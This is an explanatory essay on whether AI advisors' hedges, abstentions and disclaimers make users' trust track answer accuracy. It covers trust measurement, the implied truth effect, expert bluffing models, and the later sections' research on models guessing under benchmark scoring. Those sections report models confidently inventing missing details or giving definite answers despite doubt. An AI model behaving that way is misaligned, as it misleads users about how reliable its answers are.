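# Does an AI advisor's admission of ignorance produce warranted trust or blanket trust?

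## What warranted trust means and how experiments measure it

An AI advisor is a system that gives people answers or recommendations but leaves the decision to them, such as a chatbot that answers medical questions or a program that suggests a diagnosis. All such systems make mistakes, and many can signal doubt. A chatbot may write "I'm not sure", give no answer, or carry a standing notice that it can be wrong. These admissions are meant to help people tell good answers from bad ones, and researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction run experiments to test whether they do.

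Suppose a person asks a chatbot ten health questions, and it answers eight plainly but begins the other two with "I'm not sure". The person might double-check those two and rely on the other eight, and so accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting many right ones. The admissions might instead make the person think less of the chatbot overall and trust all ten answers less, including the right ones. Or they might make the chatbot seem honest, so that the person trusts the other eight answers even though one of them is wrong.

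Warranted trust rises and falls with the accuracy of a system's answers, while blanket trust covers all of them, right or wrong. Most of the obvious measurements cannot distinguish the two.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on autopilots, plant controllers and other automation, is the source of the definition of trust used in much of the later work. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, what the person then does with the advice. In their account, beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to actions, but several of these steps can fail. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on, or find that switching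 it on takes more effort than it saves.

People can also rely on advice without trusting the adviser. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank client who does not trust an adviser but follows the recommendation because it still looks like the best option. Another client trusts the adviser in general but rejects one particular recommendation.

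*Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) measured both how much participants trusted a text and how accurately they judged its claims. The 148 participants, all employees of one company, read AI-written biographies in which about 43% of the facts were wrong. Some read the unaltered text, while others read versions that highlighted the doubtful parts, highlighted the reliable parts, deleted the doubtful parts, or blurred them into vaguer wording. Each participant then judged whether a statement about the person was correct, with a Wikipedia link available. Compared with the unaltered text, deleting or blurring the errors raised the average trust rating from 3.22 to 3.87 on a five-point scale, a statistically significant gain. The share of statements judged correctly rose from 78% to 86% with deletion and 90% with blurring, but these gains were not significant. The extra trust had a basis,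 since the errors had been removed, but the experiment did not establish that participants' judgements improved along with their trust.

Trust ratings are therefore weak evidence about reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reached the same view in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, noting that users can rate a system highly simply because it agrees with them. Some studies measure intentions instead. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares a chat interface with a graphical dashboard, records "intended reliance", the participants' stated willingness to rely on the system in later tasks. In Lee and See's chain, this intention comes after trust and before behaviour.

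### Hedges, abstentions, disclaimers and refusals

Expressed ignorance is any statement by an advisor that it does not know or is not sure. Its forms give the user quite different information. A hedge is an answer marked as doubtful, such as "I'm not sure, but these two medicines are probably safe together." In an abstention, the system gives no answer because it lacks the knowledge or the confidence. A disclaimer is a general warning attached to every answer, like the line under many chat windows saying that AI can make mistakes. It may make users more careful overall, but it cannot help them tell which answers need more care.

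A safety refusal looks like an abstention, but the system declines because the request could lead to harm, and it may know the answer. Refusals are often worded ambiguously, as in "I'm unable to provide that information," so a user may wrongly conclude that the system doesn't know.

Research does not always separate these forms. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) searched 489,283 exchanges from real chat logs for uncertainty cues, disclaimers and refusals, each as a separate feature, but their refusal category includes any response that declines a request, whatever the reason. They also point out that chat logs show what a user typed next but not what the user believed or later decided. A user who drops the subject may have accepted the answer or gone to ask a pharmacist.

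### The judge-advisor experiment

Researchers mostly observe reliance directly with a design that *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* credits to Sniezek and Buckley (1995). The participant is the "judge", who makes the decision, and the AI is the "advisor". In the version with an initial answer, a trial runs as follows.

1. The participant reads a question and answers it alone.
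2. The AI's answer appears. In a study of expressed ignorance, one group sees it with a hedge and another group sees it without.
3. The participant gives a final answer, which may be the same as before.
4. The researchers, who know the correct answer, compare all three.

When the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate how far the participant moved toward the advice. Someone who guesses that two cities are 400 kilometres apart, sees the advice "500" and settles on 450 has moved halfway, so the advice had a weight of 50%.

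Where answers are simply right or wrong, there are eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer. Schemmer and colleagues discard the four in which the participant's first answer already matches the AI's. If a participant says "yes", the AI says "yes" and the participant sticks with "yes", nobody can tell whether the advice did anything. The other four are informative:

| First answer | AI's answer | What the participant does | Outcome |
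|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the AI's answer | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first answer | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the AI's answer | Overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first answer | Correct self-reliance |

In the broad sense, overreliance means following wrong advice and underreliance means rejecting right advice. The table and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) use a narrower definition, which counts overreliance only when wrong advice leads a participant to abandon a right answer. If a participant already believes that antibiotics cure flu and the AI agrees, that is overreliance under the broad definition but not under the narrow one, because the participant would have been wrong anyway. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies using each definition, so two papers can report "overreliance" rates that are not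 comparable.

In the other version of the experiment, the participant sees the question and the AI's answer together and makes a single decision. Only four of the 22 studies in that review used this format, while 20 collected an initial answer (some did both). Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, nevertheless prefer it, because people outside the laboratory seldom commit to an answer before they consult an AI, and a participant who has committed to one may cling to it. This objection to collecting an initial answer is especially strong for chatbots, since people often ask a health question because they have no answer of their own. With a single decision, however, the researcher doesn't know what each participant would have said unaided. A control group that works without the AI shows only how people answer on average.

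Both versions yield an agreement rate, the share of final answers that match the AI's. If agreement drops when the researchers add a hedge, the hedge had some effect, but the drop doesn't show whether that effect was good. Suppose the AI is right on two of three yes-or-no questions, and a participant follows it on two. If the participant follows the two right answers and overrides the wrong one, all three final answers are correct. If the participant follows the wrong answer and one right one, only one final answer is correct. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) uses the same proportions to show that when an AI is right 66.7% of the time and is followed 66.7% of the time, final accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%.

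### Discrimination and the blanket shift

The missing piece is a separate acceptance rate for right and for wrong answers. Discrimination is the first rate minus the second:

discrimination = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

Suppose users of a chatbot without hedges accept 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Discrimination, the gap between the two rates, is 10 percentage points. The developer adds hedges, and the rates fall to 75% and 65%. Overreliance has fallen by 15 points, but discrimination is still 10 points. This is a blanket shift, because users have become more sceptical of everything and no better at spotting errors. If the hedges had instead moved the rates to 88% and 50%, discrimination would be 38 points, and acceptance of right answers would have fallen by only 2 points.

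Researchers still need to report both rates, because the difference alone doesn't show how often users accept advice. Users who accept 50% of right answers and 12% of wrong ones also score 38 points, but they reject half of the good advice.

The consequences for final accuracy depend on how good the advisor is. Schoeffer and colleagues start from a simple identity: a final decision is correct when the user follows right advice or overrides wrong advice. (This holds for yes-or-no questions, where rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one.) Applied to an advisor that is right 80% of the time and to one that is right 40% of the time, the example gives these figures:

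| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | Final accuracy, 80% advisor | Final accuracy, 40% advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 76% | 48% |
| Blanket shift | 75% | 65% | 10 points | 67% | 51% |
| Gain in discrimination | 88% | 50% | 38 points | 80.4% | 65.2% |

With the good advisor, the blanket shift lowers accuracy by nine points. With the poor advisor, it raises accuracy by three, but only because users follow a bad source less often; they have learned nothing about which answers are wrong. If both acceptance rates fall by an amount *d* and the advisor's accuracy is *p*, final accuracy changes by (1 − 2*p*) × *d*, which is positive whenever the advisor is right less than half the time. When a question has many possible answers, the advisor must be even less accurate for the shift to help, because people who reject a wrong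 answer may replace it with another wrong one. If they find the right answer half the time, the shift helps only when the advisor's accuracy is below one third. Schoeffer and colleagues note that following a good advisor more often also raises expected accuracy with no improvement in judgment. So a rise in final accuracy does not show that users discriminate better.

Some common standards for "too much" reliance also fail on this example. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* lists several, including one that treats reliance as excessive when users accept advice more often than the system is right. The advisor here is right 80% of the time, and users first accept 88% of its answers, which is excessive by that standard. The blanket shift lowers acceptance to 73%, which meets the standard even though the shift is useless. The gain in discrimination is useful but lowers acceptance only to 80.4%,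 which still counts as excessive.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, noticed a related contradiction in published experiments. In the top row of the table, users of the 80% advisor end up at 76%, worse than if they had followed it every time. That suggests they rely on it too little. Yet they accept four out of five wrong answers, which suggests they rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues resolve this by splitting the loss in two. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the person's own answer differs from it. They then compare three scores:

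- *R*, the score of an ideally rational person with the same information;
- *R*ᵐ, the best score possible for someone with the participants' actual reliance level;
- *B*, the score that the participants achieved.

The gap between *R* and *R*ᵐ, called reliance loss, comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. The gap between *R*ᵐ and *B*, called discrimination loss, comes from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the most that a rational person could gain from combining human and AI answers case by case, compared with always using whichever is better overall. The method needs the participants' unaided answers, so it can be used only in the version of the experiment that collects them.

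### Where "warranted" and "calibrated" come from

The human-factors tradition speaks of calibrated trust. For Lee and See, trust is well calibrated when its level matches what the automation can do. Overtrust leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a failed navigation system take them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground. Distrust leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them. (Applied to an AI's own output, calibration means something different: the agreement between its stated confidence and how often it is right.)

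Lee and See add two properties that are closely relevant to expressed ignorance. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of the whole system. If an advisor admits ignorance on two answers out of ten, a user with specific trust doubts only those two, while a user whose trust has low specificity marks down all ten.

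*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines trust as warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. The paper's counterexample is trust based on an attractive interface. Such trust will often turn out to be right, because well-funded products tend to have both good interfaces and good models. But it is unwarranted, because it would not change if the model got worse and the interface stayed the same. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise notes that trust can be appropriate, in that it fits the system's quality, without being warranted. Distrust can also be warranted, when a real weakness in the system causes it.

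Jacovi and colleagues also ask what it means to trust that a model is correct. They imagine two models that are each right half the time. One errs at random, while the other errs in a pattern that the user can learn, so the user knows when to believe it. Only the second model gives the user grounds to trust any of its answers. Hedges can provide such a pattern if they accompany wrong answers more often than right ones.

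Jacovi and colleagues propose testing whether trust is warranted by measuring it, changing the system's real quality, and measuring it again. To apply this test to the chatbot with ten health questions, researchers could keep the two admissions and their wording but move them from the answers most likely to be wrong to two answers picked at random. If people trusted the remaining eight just as much as before, the admissions would be raising trust regardless of the answers' quality, as the handsome interface does. The comparison is fair only if participants can notice the change, either from their own knowledge or by learning which answers were right. They also need something to lose, since on Jacovi and colleagues' account trust does not arise without risk. Do and Geyer could only ask their participants to imagine being journalists whose reputations would suffer from mistakes, a much milder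 risk than acting on a wrong answer about one's own medicines.

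## What an admission of ignorance should imply about the other answers

The chatbot's two admissions justify more trust in its other eight answers only if they came on questions it would otherwise have gotten wrong. How much more trust they justify depends on four quantities.

Let *a* be the share of all questions that the system would get right if it answered every one. Coverage, *k*, is the share it does answer, and selective accuracy, *s*, is the share of right answers among those. The last quantity, *w*, is the share it would have got right among the questions it withheld. Overall accuracy is the average of *s* and *w*, weighted by the size of the two groups:

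*a* = *k* × *s* + (1 − *k*) × *w*

Rearranging the terms shows how far the remaining answers exceed the system's average:

*s* = *a* + (1 − *k*) × (*s* − *w*)

The bonus is the share of questions the system declines to answer, multiplied by the difference between its accuracy on the questions it answers and the accuracy it would have had on the rest. If the two accuracies are equal, the bonus is zero, however often the system admits ignorance.

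Take a system that would get 70 of 100 questions right and that withholds 20 of them:

| Which 20 it withholds | Right answers lost | Errors left among the other 80 | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only errors | 0 | 10 | 87.5% |
| Mostly errors | 6 | 16 | 80% |
| A random 20 | 14 | 24 | 70% |
| Only right answers | 20 | 30 | 62.5% |

In the "mostly errors" case, the system would have been right on 30% of the withheld questions and is right on 80% of the rest. Multiplying that 50-point gap by the 20% withheld gives the 10-point rise. The bottom row is an extreme case, but a milder version could easily occur. For example, a developer might train a chatbot to be cautious about vaccines, a subject it knows well, and leave it confident about rare diseases.

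A user sees 80 answers and 20 admissions in every row, but can't see *w*, the number that matters, because nobody knows what the system would have answered instead of admitting ignorance. Hedges are better in this respect, since a hedged answer can turn out right or wrong like any other. The user can still calculate the upper limit of selective accuracy, which is *a* divided by *k*. Because of this limit, rare admissions justify very little extra trust. A 70% system that withholds answers to 5% of questions reaches at most 73.7%, even if every admission replaces an error.

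### When extra trust does net harm

Users may of course raise their trust by more than the identity allows. Whether this leaves them worse off depends on the total number of errors they accept. Extra trust does net harm when

errors left × new acceptance rate > errors before × old acceptance rate

Suppose the 70% system answers all 100 questions and users accept 60% of its wrong answers, or 18 of the 30. If it instead abstains on 20 questions at random, 24 wrong answers remain, and users accept more than 18 of them once their acceptance rate exceeds 75%. If the admissions make the chatbot seem honest and the rate rises to 80%, users accept about 19 wrong answers and also lose 14 right ones.

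When the system withholds mostly errors, only 16 wrong answers remain. Even if users accept all of them, the total stays below the original 18. But this depends on how many wrong answers users accepted at first. If they had accepted only 40%, or 12 of the 30, the same abstentions would increase the total whenever users accepted more than 75% of the remaining wrong answers.

Hedging leaves less room than abstaining for trust in the other answers to rise before users accept more errors overall, because users can still accept the doubtful answers. Suppose the system hedges the same 20 answers instead of withholding them, and users start by accepting 60% of the 30 wrong answers, or 18, as before. Fourteen of the wrong answers are hedged and 16 are plain. If acceptance of the plain wrong answers rises to 80%, users accept about 13 of them, and the total exceeds 18 if they also accept more than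 37% of the hedged errors.

The condition includes only errors that users take from the system. It leaves out any mistakes users make when they get no answer and then guess or rely on a worse source.

### The implied truth effect

People draw conclusions from a missing warning, and the best evidence comes from social media. In December 2016 Facebook began putting "Disputed" tags on stories that fact-checkers had debunked. Fact-checkers cannot get to every story, so a false headline may lack a tag because nobody has checked it. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, asked whether tagging some false headlines makes people believe the untagged ones more.

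They began with a formal model of a rational reader, who has prior beliefs about how likely a headline is to be true, how likely fact-checkers are to have examined it, and how often fact-checkers make mistakes. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, then gives the reader's belief in the headline after seeing a tag or no tag. A tag lowers that belief and a missing tag raises it, because true headlines are more likely than false ones to go untagged (provided fact-checkers do better than a coin toss).

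Suppose half of all headlines are true, and fact-checkers examine half of all headlines without error and tag the false ones. Out of 100 headlines, the 50 true ones and 25 of the false ones carry no tag, so an untagged headline has a 67% chance of being true. If fact-checkers examine only one headline in ten, the chance is 53%. The effect depends on how thorough the reader thinks the checking is. It should vanish if fact-checkers also tag the headlines they find to be true, because a missing tag then means only that nobody has checked.

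In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. One group saw no tags, and the other saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered ratings of the tagged headlines by 0.032 and raised ratings of the untagged ones by 0.011. The rise was a blanket shift, about the same for true and false headlines. Both effects were small, perhaps because many participants overlooked the tag.

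The second experiment used a more conspicuous warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture, and asked 1,568 social media users which headlines they would consider sharing. The instructions said that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines. A third group also saw "TRUE" stamped on most of the true headlines. The shares of headlines that participants would consider sharing were as follows:

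| | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |

With only "FALSE" stamps, participants became more willing to share unstamped headlines, and the increase was larger for false headlines than for true ones. The gap between their willingness to share true and false headlines, a rough analogue of discrimination, shrank from 11 points to 8. Adding "TRUE" stamps slightly reversed the effect, making participants less willing to share unstamped headlines than with no stamps. Participants' explanations fit the model. With only "FALSE" stamps, 38% thought that fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines, compared with 16% when some headlines carried "TRUE" stamps.

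The identity for selective accuracy suggests that the implied truth effect is partly warranted. In the first experiment, half of all the headlines were true. Once six false ones were tagged, 12 of the 18 untagged headlines were true, or 67%. In the second, tagging raised the share of true headlines among those left untagged from 50% to 80%. A rational reader who knew how the labelling worked should have believed untagged headlines considerably more than before, and far more than participants in the first experiment did. However, this reader would also put more trust in the untagged false headlines, when only the true ones warrant it.

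The net-harm condition applies here too. In the second experiment, participants who saw no "FALSE" stamps would have considered sharing an average of 4.8 of the 16 false headlines. With stamps on 12 of them, the average fell to 3.4, so the warnings helped overall, but they could do harm if they covered fewer of the false headlines. Pennycook and colleagues estimated that the break-even point comes when about one third of false headlines are tagged. The raw sharing figures give 32%, and the accuracy ratings from the first experiment give roughly a quarter. Both calculations assume that the effect stays the same size as coverage falls, but in the model it shrinks when readers believe that most headlines go unchecked.

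In a similar experiment with 2,994 people in May 2017, *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2021) found no statistically significant effect of this kind. Participants in the tag groups saw tags on four of six false headlines. Their belief in the untagged false headlines rose by 0.02 points on a four-point scale with "Disputed" tags and by 0.04 with "Rated false" tags. Both figures are close to the effect of about 0.03 that Pennycook and Rand reported on the same scale, but the experiment was too small to detect an effect of that size, so it is weak evidence either way.

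Later work on labels for AI-generated images mostly supports the effect. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026), showed 877 German Instagram users six real and six AI-generated images. Some participants saw labels on three of the AI-generated ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the labels lowered belief that the events in those images had happened by about 0.09 and raised it for the unlabelled images by 0.019, about one fifth as much. The rise was significant for real images (0.024) but not for AI-generated ones (0.011). This could mean that labels helped participants tell real images from AI-generated ones among those left unlabelled, but the study was too small to establish that the two rises differed. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, with 11,044 participants in two experiments, also found that labelling only some content made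 the rest seem more authentic.

People sometimes draw conclusions from a missing label about things the label doesn't cover. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a survey experiment with more than 1,300 participants in the United States and Europe, found that false claims seemed more credible when they came with human-made images and AI labels were in use elsewhere. Participants could correctly infer from the missing label that a person had made the image, but not that the claim was true. Similarly, if an AI advisor flagged doubtful facts but not doubtful reasoning, users might assume that both were sound in an unflagged answer.

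Some partial signals don't raise trust in what they leave out. Celadin, Capraro and colleagues gave news sources trustworthiness ratings of one to five stars. Participants became less likely to share false headlines and better at telling them from true ones, and the researchers also observed a positive spillover effect. Unlike a warning tag, a rating can be good or bad, so people have less reason to read a missing one as approval.

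General warnings had the opposite effect to tags. Clayton and colleagues also showed some participants a message about misleading articles before any headlines. Like a disclaimer, the message applied to every headline. It lowered belief in false headlines by 0.08 points and in true ones by 0.12.

### When an admission points to a weak system

A chatbot that writes "I don't know" reveals something about itself, unlike a fact-checker who tags somebody else's headline. To a user who is still working out how good the chatbot is, the admission may have removed a likely error, but it may also be a sign that the chatbot knows little. The user's estimate of *s* − *w* goes up, while the estimate of *a* goes down.

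Suppose a new user thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be strong, with 90% of its answers right, or weak, with 50% right. If it answers all ten of the user's questions, the user should expect 70% of the answers to be right. Suppose instead that it withholds two answers, and that both kinds of chatbot tend to withhold their worst, which raises accuracy on the remaining eight to 95% for a strong chatbot and 60% for a weak one. If both kinds were equally likely to withhold two answers out of ten, the user should expect 77.5% of the remaining eight to be right.

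But a weak chatbot will usually have more to admit. Say that two admissions in ten questions are four times as likely from a weak chatbot as from a strong one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this chatbot is strong falls from 50% to 20%. The expected accuracy of the remaining answers is

0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 60% = 67%

The admissions made the remaining answers of both kinds of chatbot more accurate, but the user should trust those answers slightly less than if the chatbot had answered everything, because the admissions also make it more likely that the chatbot is weak. This result depends on how much more often a weak chatbot makes two admissions than a strong one does. If it does so only twice as often, expected accuracy rises to 72%. At two and a half times as often, the admissions should leave the user's trust unchanged.

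The user's experience matters for the same reason. Someone who has checked a chatbot's answers for a year has a firm estimate of its overall accuracy, and two more admissions hardly change it. Well-placed admissions should mainly increase that person's trust in the remaining answers. A first-time user may reasonably trust the remaining answers less. So participants in an experiment are not necessarily wrong if admissions lower their trust in the remaining answers. Whether they are wrong depends on what they believed about the system beforehand and on how often good and bad systems admit ignorance.

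### Why experts avoid saying "I don't know"

If admitting ignorance makes an advisor look weak, an advisor who cares about its reputation has a motive to bluff. Backus and Little modeled this problem for experts who advise politicians. In their model, experts want to seem competent, and some questions are impossible for anyone to answer. An expert who says "I don't know" may therefore be incompetent, or may be competent and facing an impossible question.

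A simplified version with round numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose 60 of 100 experts are competent and half of all questions are answerable. Competent experts can answer all of those, and incompetent experts can answer none. If everyone is honest, 30 competent and 40 incompetent experts say "I don't know", so a politician who hears this should put the chance of competence at 30 in 70, or 43%. Anyone who gives an answer must be competent. A stumped expert can therefore raise their reputation from 43% to 100% by making something up, so the experts will not all stay honest.

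Checking whether experts' answers come true may not be enough to stop them from guessing. A guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, so even if a wrong answer completely destroyed an expert's reputation, guessing would still be worth 50% on average, more than the 43% for honesty.

Backus and Little propose checking whether the question was answerable instead. The politician might ask other experts in the field. If the question turns out to be impossible, "I don't know" was the right response and is no evidence about competence, so the expert's reputation stays at 60%. A confident answer to the same question must have been a bluff. This gives competent experts a strong reason to be honest, because they know that any question they can't answer is impossible.

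Incompetent experts cannot tell whether a question is impossible or merely beyond them. If they admit ignorance, their reputation is 60% on impossible questions and zero on answerable ones, for an average of 30%. If they guess and nobody checks the answer, they pass for competent on every answerable question, for an average of 50%. If the politician also checks the answers, the average for guessing falls to 25%. In this example, checking the difficulty of the question is enough to make competent experts honest, but incompetent ones admit ignorance only if somebody checks the answers too.

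If users mark a chatbot down for every admission of ignorance, its developer has a commercial reason to make it guess. Telling users why a question is hard can help here too. Suppose someone asks whether two medicines are safe together. If the chatbot replies only "I don't know", the user cannot tell whether the chatbot is weak or the question is hard. If it replies that nobody has tested the combination, a pharmacist can check that statement, and if it is true, the user has no reason to think less of the chatbot's other answers.

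## Whether AI systems admit ignorance when they are in fact wrong

When a chatbot says "I don't know", the user can't see what it would have answered. Researchers can find out by making the system answer every question before they ask how confident it is or let it withdraw the answer. They then grade all the answers, including the withdrawn ones, to check whether the system admitted ignorance on the questions it got wrong.

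### How researchers measure it

When a system states its confidence as a percentage, researchers can draw a calibration curve. They group the answers by stated confidence and work out what share of each group is right. If the system is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. But a system that gets 70 of 100 questions right and attaches "70% sure" to every answer is also perfectly calibrated. Because its stated confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, it is as useless for finding errors as a disclaimer.

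Confidence must also be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

A developer turns confidence into abstentions by setting a threshold, and the system withholds any answer whose confidence falls below it. Suppose a system would get 70 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. Of its answers, 45 of the 50 high-confidence ones are right, as are 18 of the 30 medium-confidence ones and 7 of the 20 low-confidence ones.

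| What it withholds | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Low confidence | 80% | 79% | 43% | 10% |
| Low and medium confidence | 50% | 90% | 83% | 36% |

The last column shows false abstention, which is withholding answers that would have been right. The system's knowledge and confidence are the same in all three rows, and only the threshold differs. So high selective accuracy may just mean that the developer chose a cautious setting. To compare two systems fairly, researchers plot selective accuracy at every level of coverage, or report abstention rates for both wrong and right answers.

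### Why scoring rewards a guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident errors to two stages of development. A language model first learns to predict text from a vast collection of documents. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model cannot work out one person's from another's. The paper's analysis implies that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but most of the benchmarks that developers compete on give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance.

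When a test gives one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know," guessing scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Even a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring the point. Suppose two systems each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first admits ignorance on the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on those 40, gets 10 right, and scores 70 with 30 wrong answers.

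If a wrong answer costs *c* points, the average value of a guess becomes

*p* − *c* × (1 − *p*)

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *c* / (1 + *c*). With a penalty of one point, guessing pays above 50% confidence. With three points, it pays above 75%, and with nine, above 90%. At a one-point penalty, the guessing system in the example drops from 70 to 40 while the honest one stays at 60. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the penalty in the instructions, so that a system can be expected to adjust its threshold to it.

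OpenAI published an example from its own models alongside the paper in September 2025. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the older o4-mini got 24% right, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts the older model first, although it made almost three times as many errors. When the models did answer, the older one was right 24% of the time and the newer one 46% of the time.

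### Questions that have no answer

Sometimes "I don't know" is the right response for any advisor, however knowledgeable. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at the prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without mentioning the dog's weight. The benchmark has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some lack a key detail, like the dog's weight, while others rest on a false premise, ask about events after the model's training, or have no known answer. The benchmark also includes answerable questions to catch models that abstain when they shouldn't.

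The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. Abstaining here includes hedging, adding caveats and pointing out what is missing. Another language model judged the responses and was right on 88% of a human-checked sample, so small differences between models mean little.

Recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the models did abstain, ranged from nearly perfect on one set of known unknowns to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Model size barely mattered, as Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters did about equally well. Precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, was generally high. The models more often failed by answering when they should have abstained than by abstaining when they should have answered.

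Reasoning training made this failure worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained to reason step by step, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, even in mathematics and science, the focus of such training. Letting the models reason for longer raised their accuracy on reasoning tasks but generally made them abstain even less. They often invented the missing detail, and some gave a definite final answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning.

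A plausible explanation is that this kind of training often rewards a correct final answer that a program can check, so a guess may be rewarded but an admission of ignorance never is. The training stage with such rewards also lowered abstention in Tülu 3, a separate series of models whose developers released a copy after each stage. But the 24% comes from only two pairs of models, and all the models in the benchmark are now old (GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro were among the strongest). The result is good evidence that better reasoning need not bring better admissions, but it is a poor guide to how current models behave. A carefully written system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) raised abstention considerably, so some of the failure lay in the models' default behaviour.

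A model could also do well on this benchmark and still be poor at flagging its own errors. It can detect that the question omits the dog's weight by reading carefully, but to detect that a drug interaction it only partly recalls may be false, it needs some way to gauge how reliable its own knowledge is.

### What stated confidence measures

In June 2026, Kumaran tested the second ability in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence, without being told that they could later abstain. Each model then saw its own answer again and chose whether to send it to a fictitious user or replace it with "I don't know". Kumaran could then compare each confidence rating and later decision with whether the answer was correct.

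Stated confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC that was 0.16 higher on average across all the tests. In the four models that didn't reason step by step, its AUROC for correctness was only 0.51 to 0.68. The probability that the model had assigned to its chosen option did better, at 0.62 to 0.80, but chatbot users normally see only the words. In an extreme case, Gemma 4 gave a confidence of 100 for more than 98% of its answers on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test on which none of the four models got even half the questions right.

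The gap of 0.16 could arise simply because a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. Confidence would then predict abstention very well, however weakly it tracked the truth. To test this, Kumaran statistically removed the part of stated confidence that the hidden probabilities could explain. If the rest were only noise, it should have predicted neither abstention nor correctness. It predicted abstention with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance. Stated confidence therefore seems to reflect the model's readiness to stand by an answer as well as evidence about the answer.

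Measurements inside Gemma 4 are consistent with this. Kumaran trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity just after it had answered, before any mention of abstaining. They predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of about 0.94, but whether its answer was correct with only 0.66. The statistical argument is weaker for models that reason step by step, because the hidden probability of the final answer captures less of their uncertainty. In four of seven comparisons among those models, stated confidence predicted correctness better than the hidden probability did. Even so, the decision to abstain was still easier to predict than correctness in those models.

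Every model still abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones in every test, by 3 to 26 percentage points. A 3-point gap is almost useless. If a system is right on 60 of 100 questions and abstains on 50% of its wrong answers and 47% of its right ones, it withholds 48 answers, and 61% of the remaining answers are right, compared with 60% of the full set.

The number of abstentions also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. GPT-4o abstained on 72% of questions in a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA when the prompt included a caution, and on 35% when Kumaran left the caution out. It gave its first answers before seeing either prompt, so the wording didn't affect what it knew. All four models in that test got at least 54% of the questions right, so at most 46 answers per 100 questions were wrong. With the caution, GPT-4o must therefore have withheld at least 26 right answers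 per 100 questions.

### Frontier models in late 2026

The newest public comparison is *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of hard factual questions on health, law, business and other fields from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model loses a point for a wrong answer but not for admitting ignorance. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67, having answered 79% of the questions correctly. These figures postdate November 9, 2026, when Anthropic announced the model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

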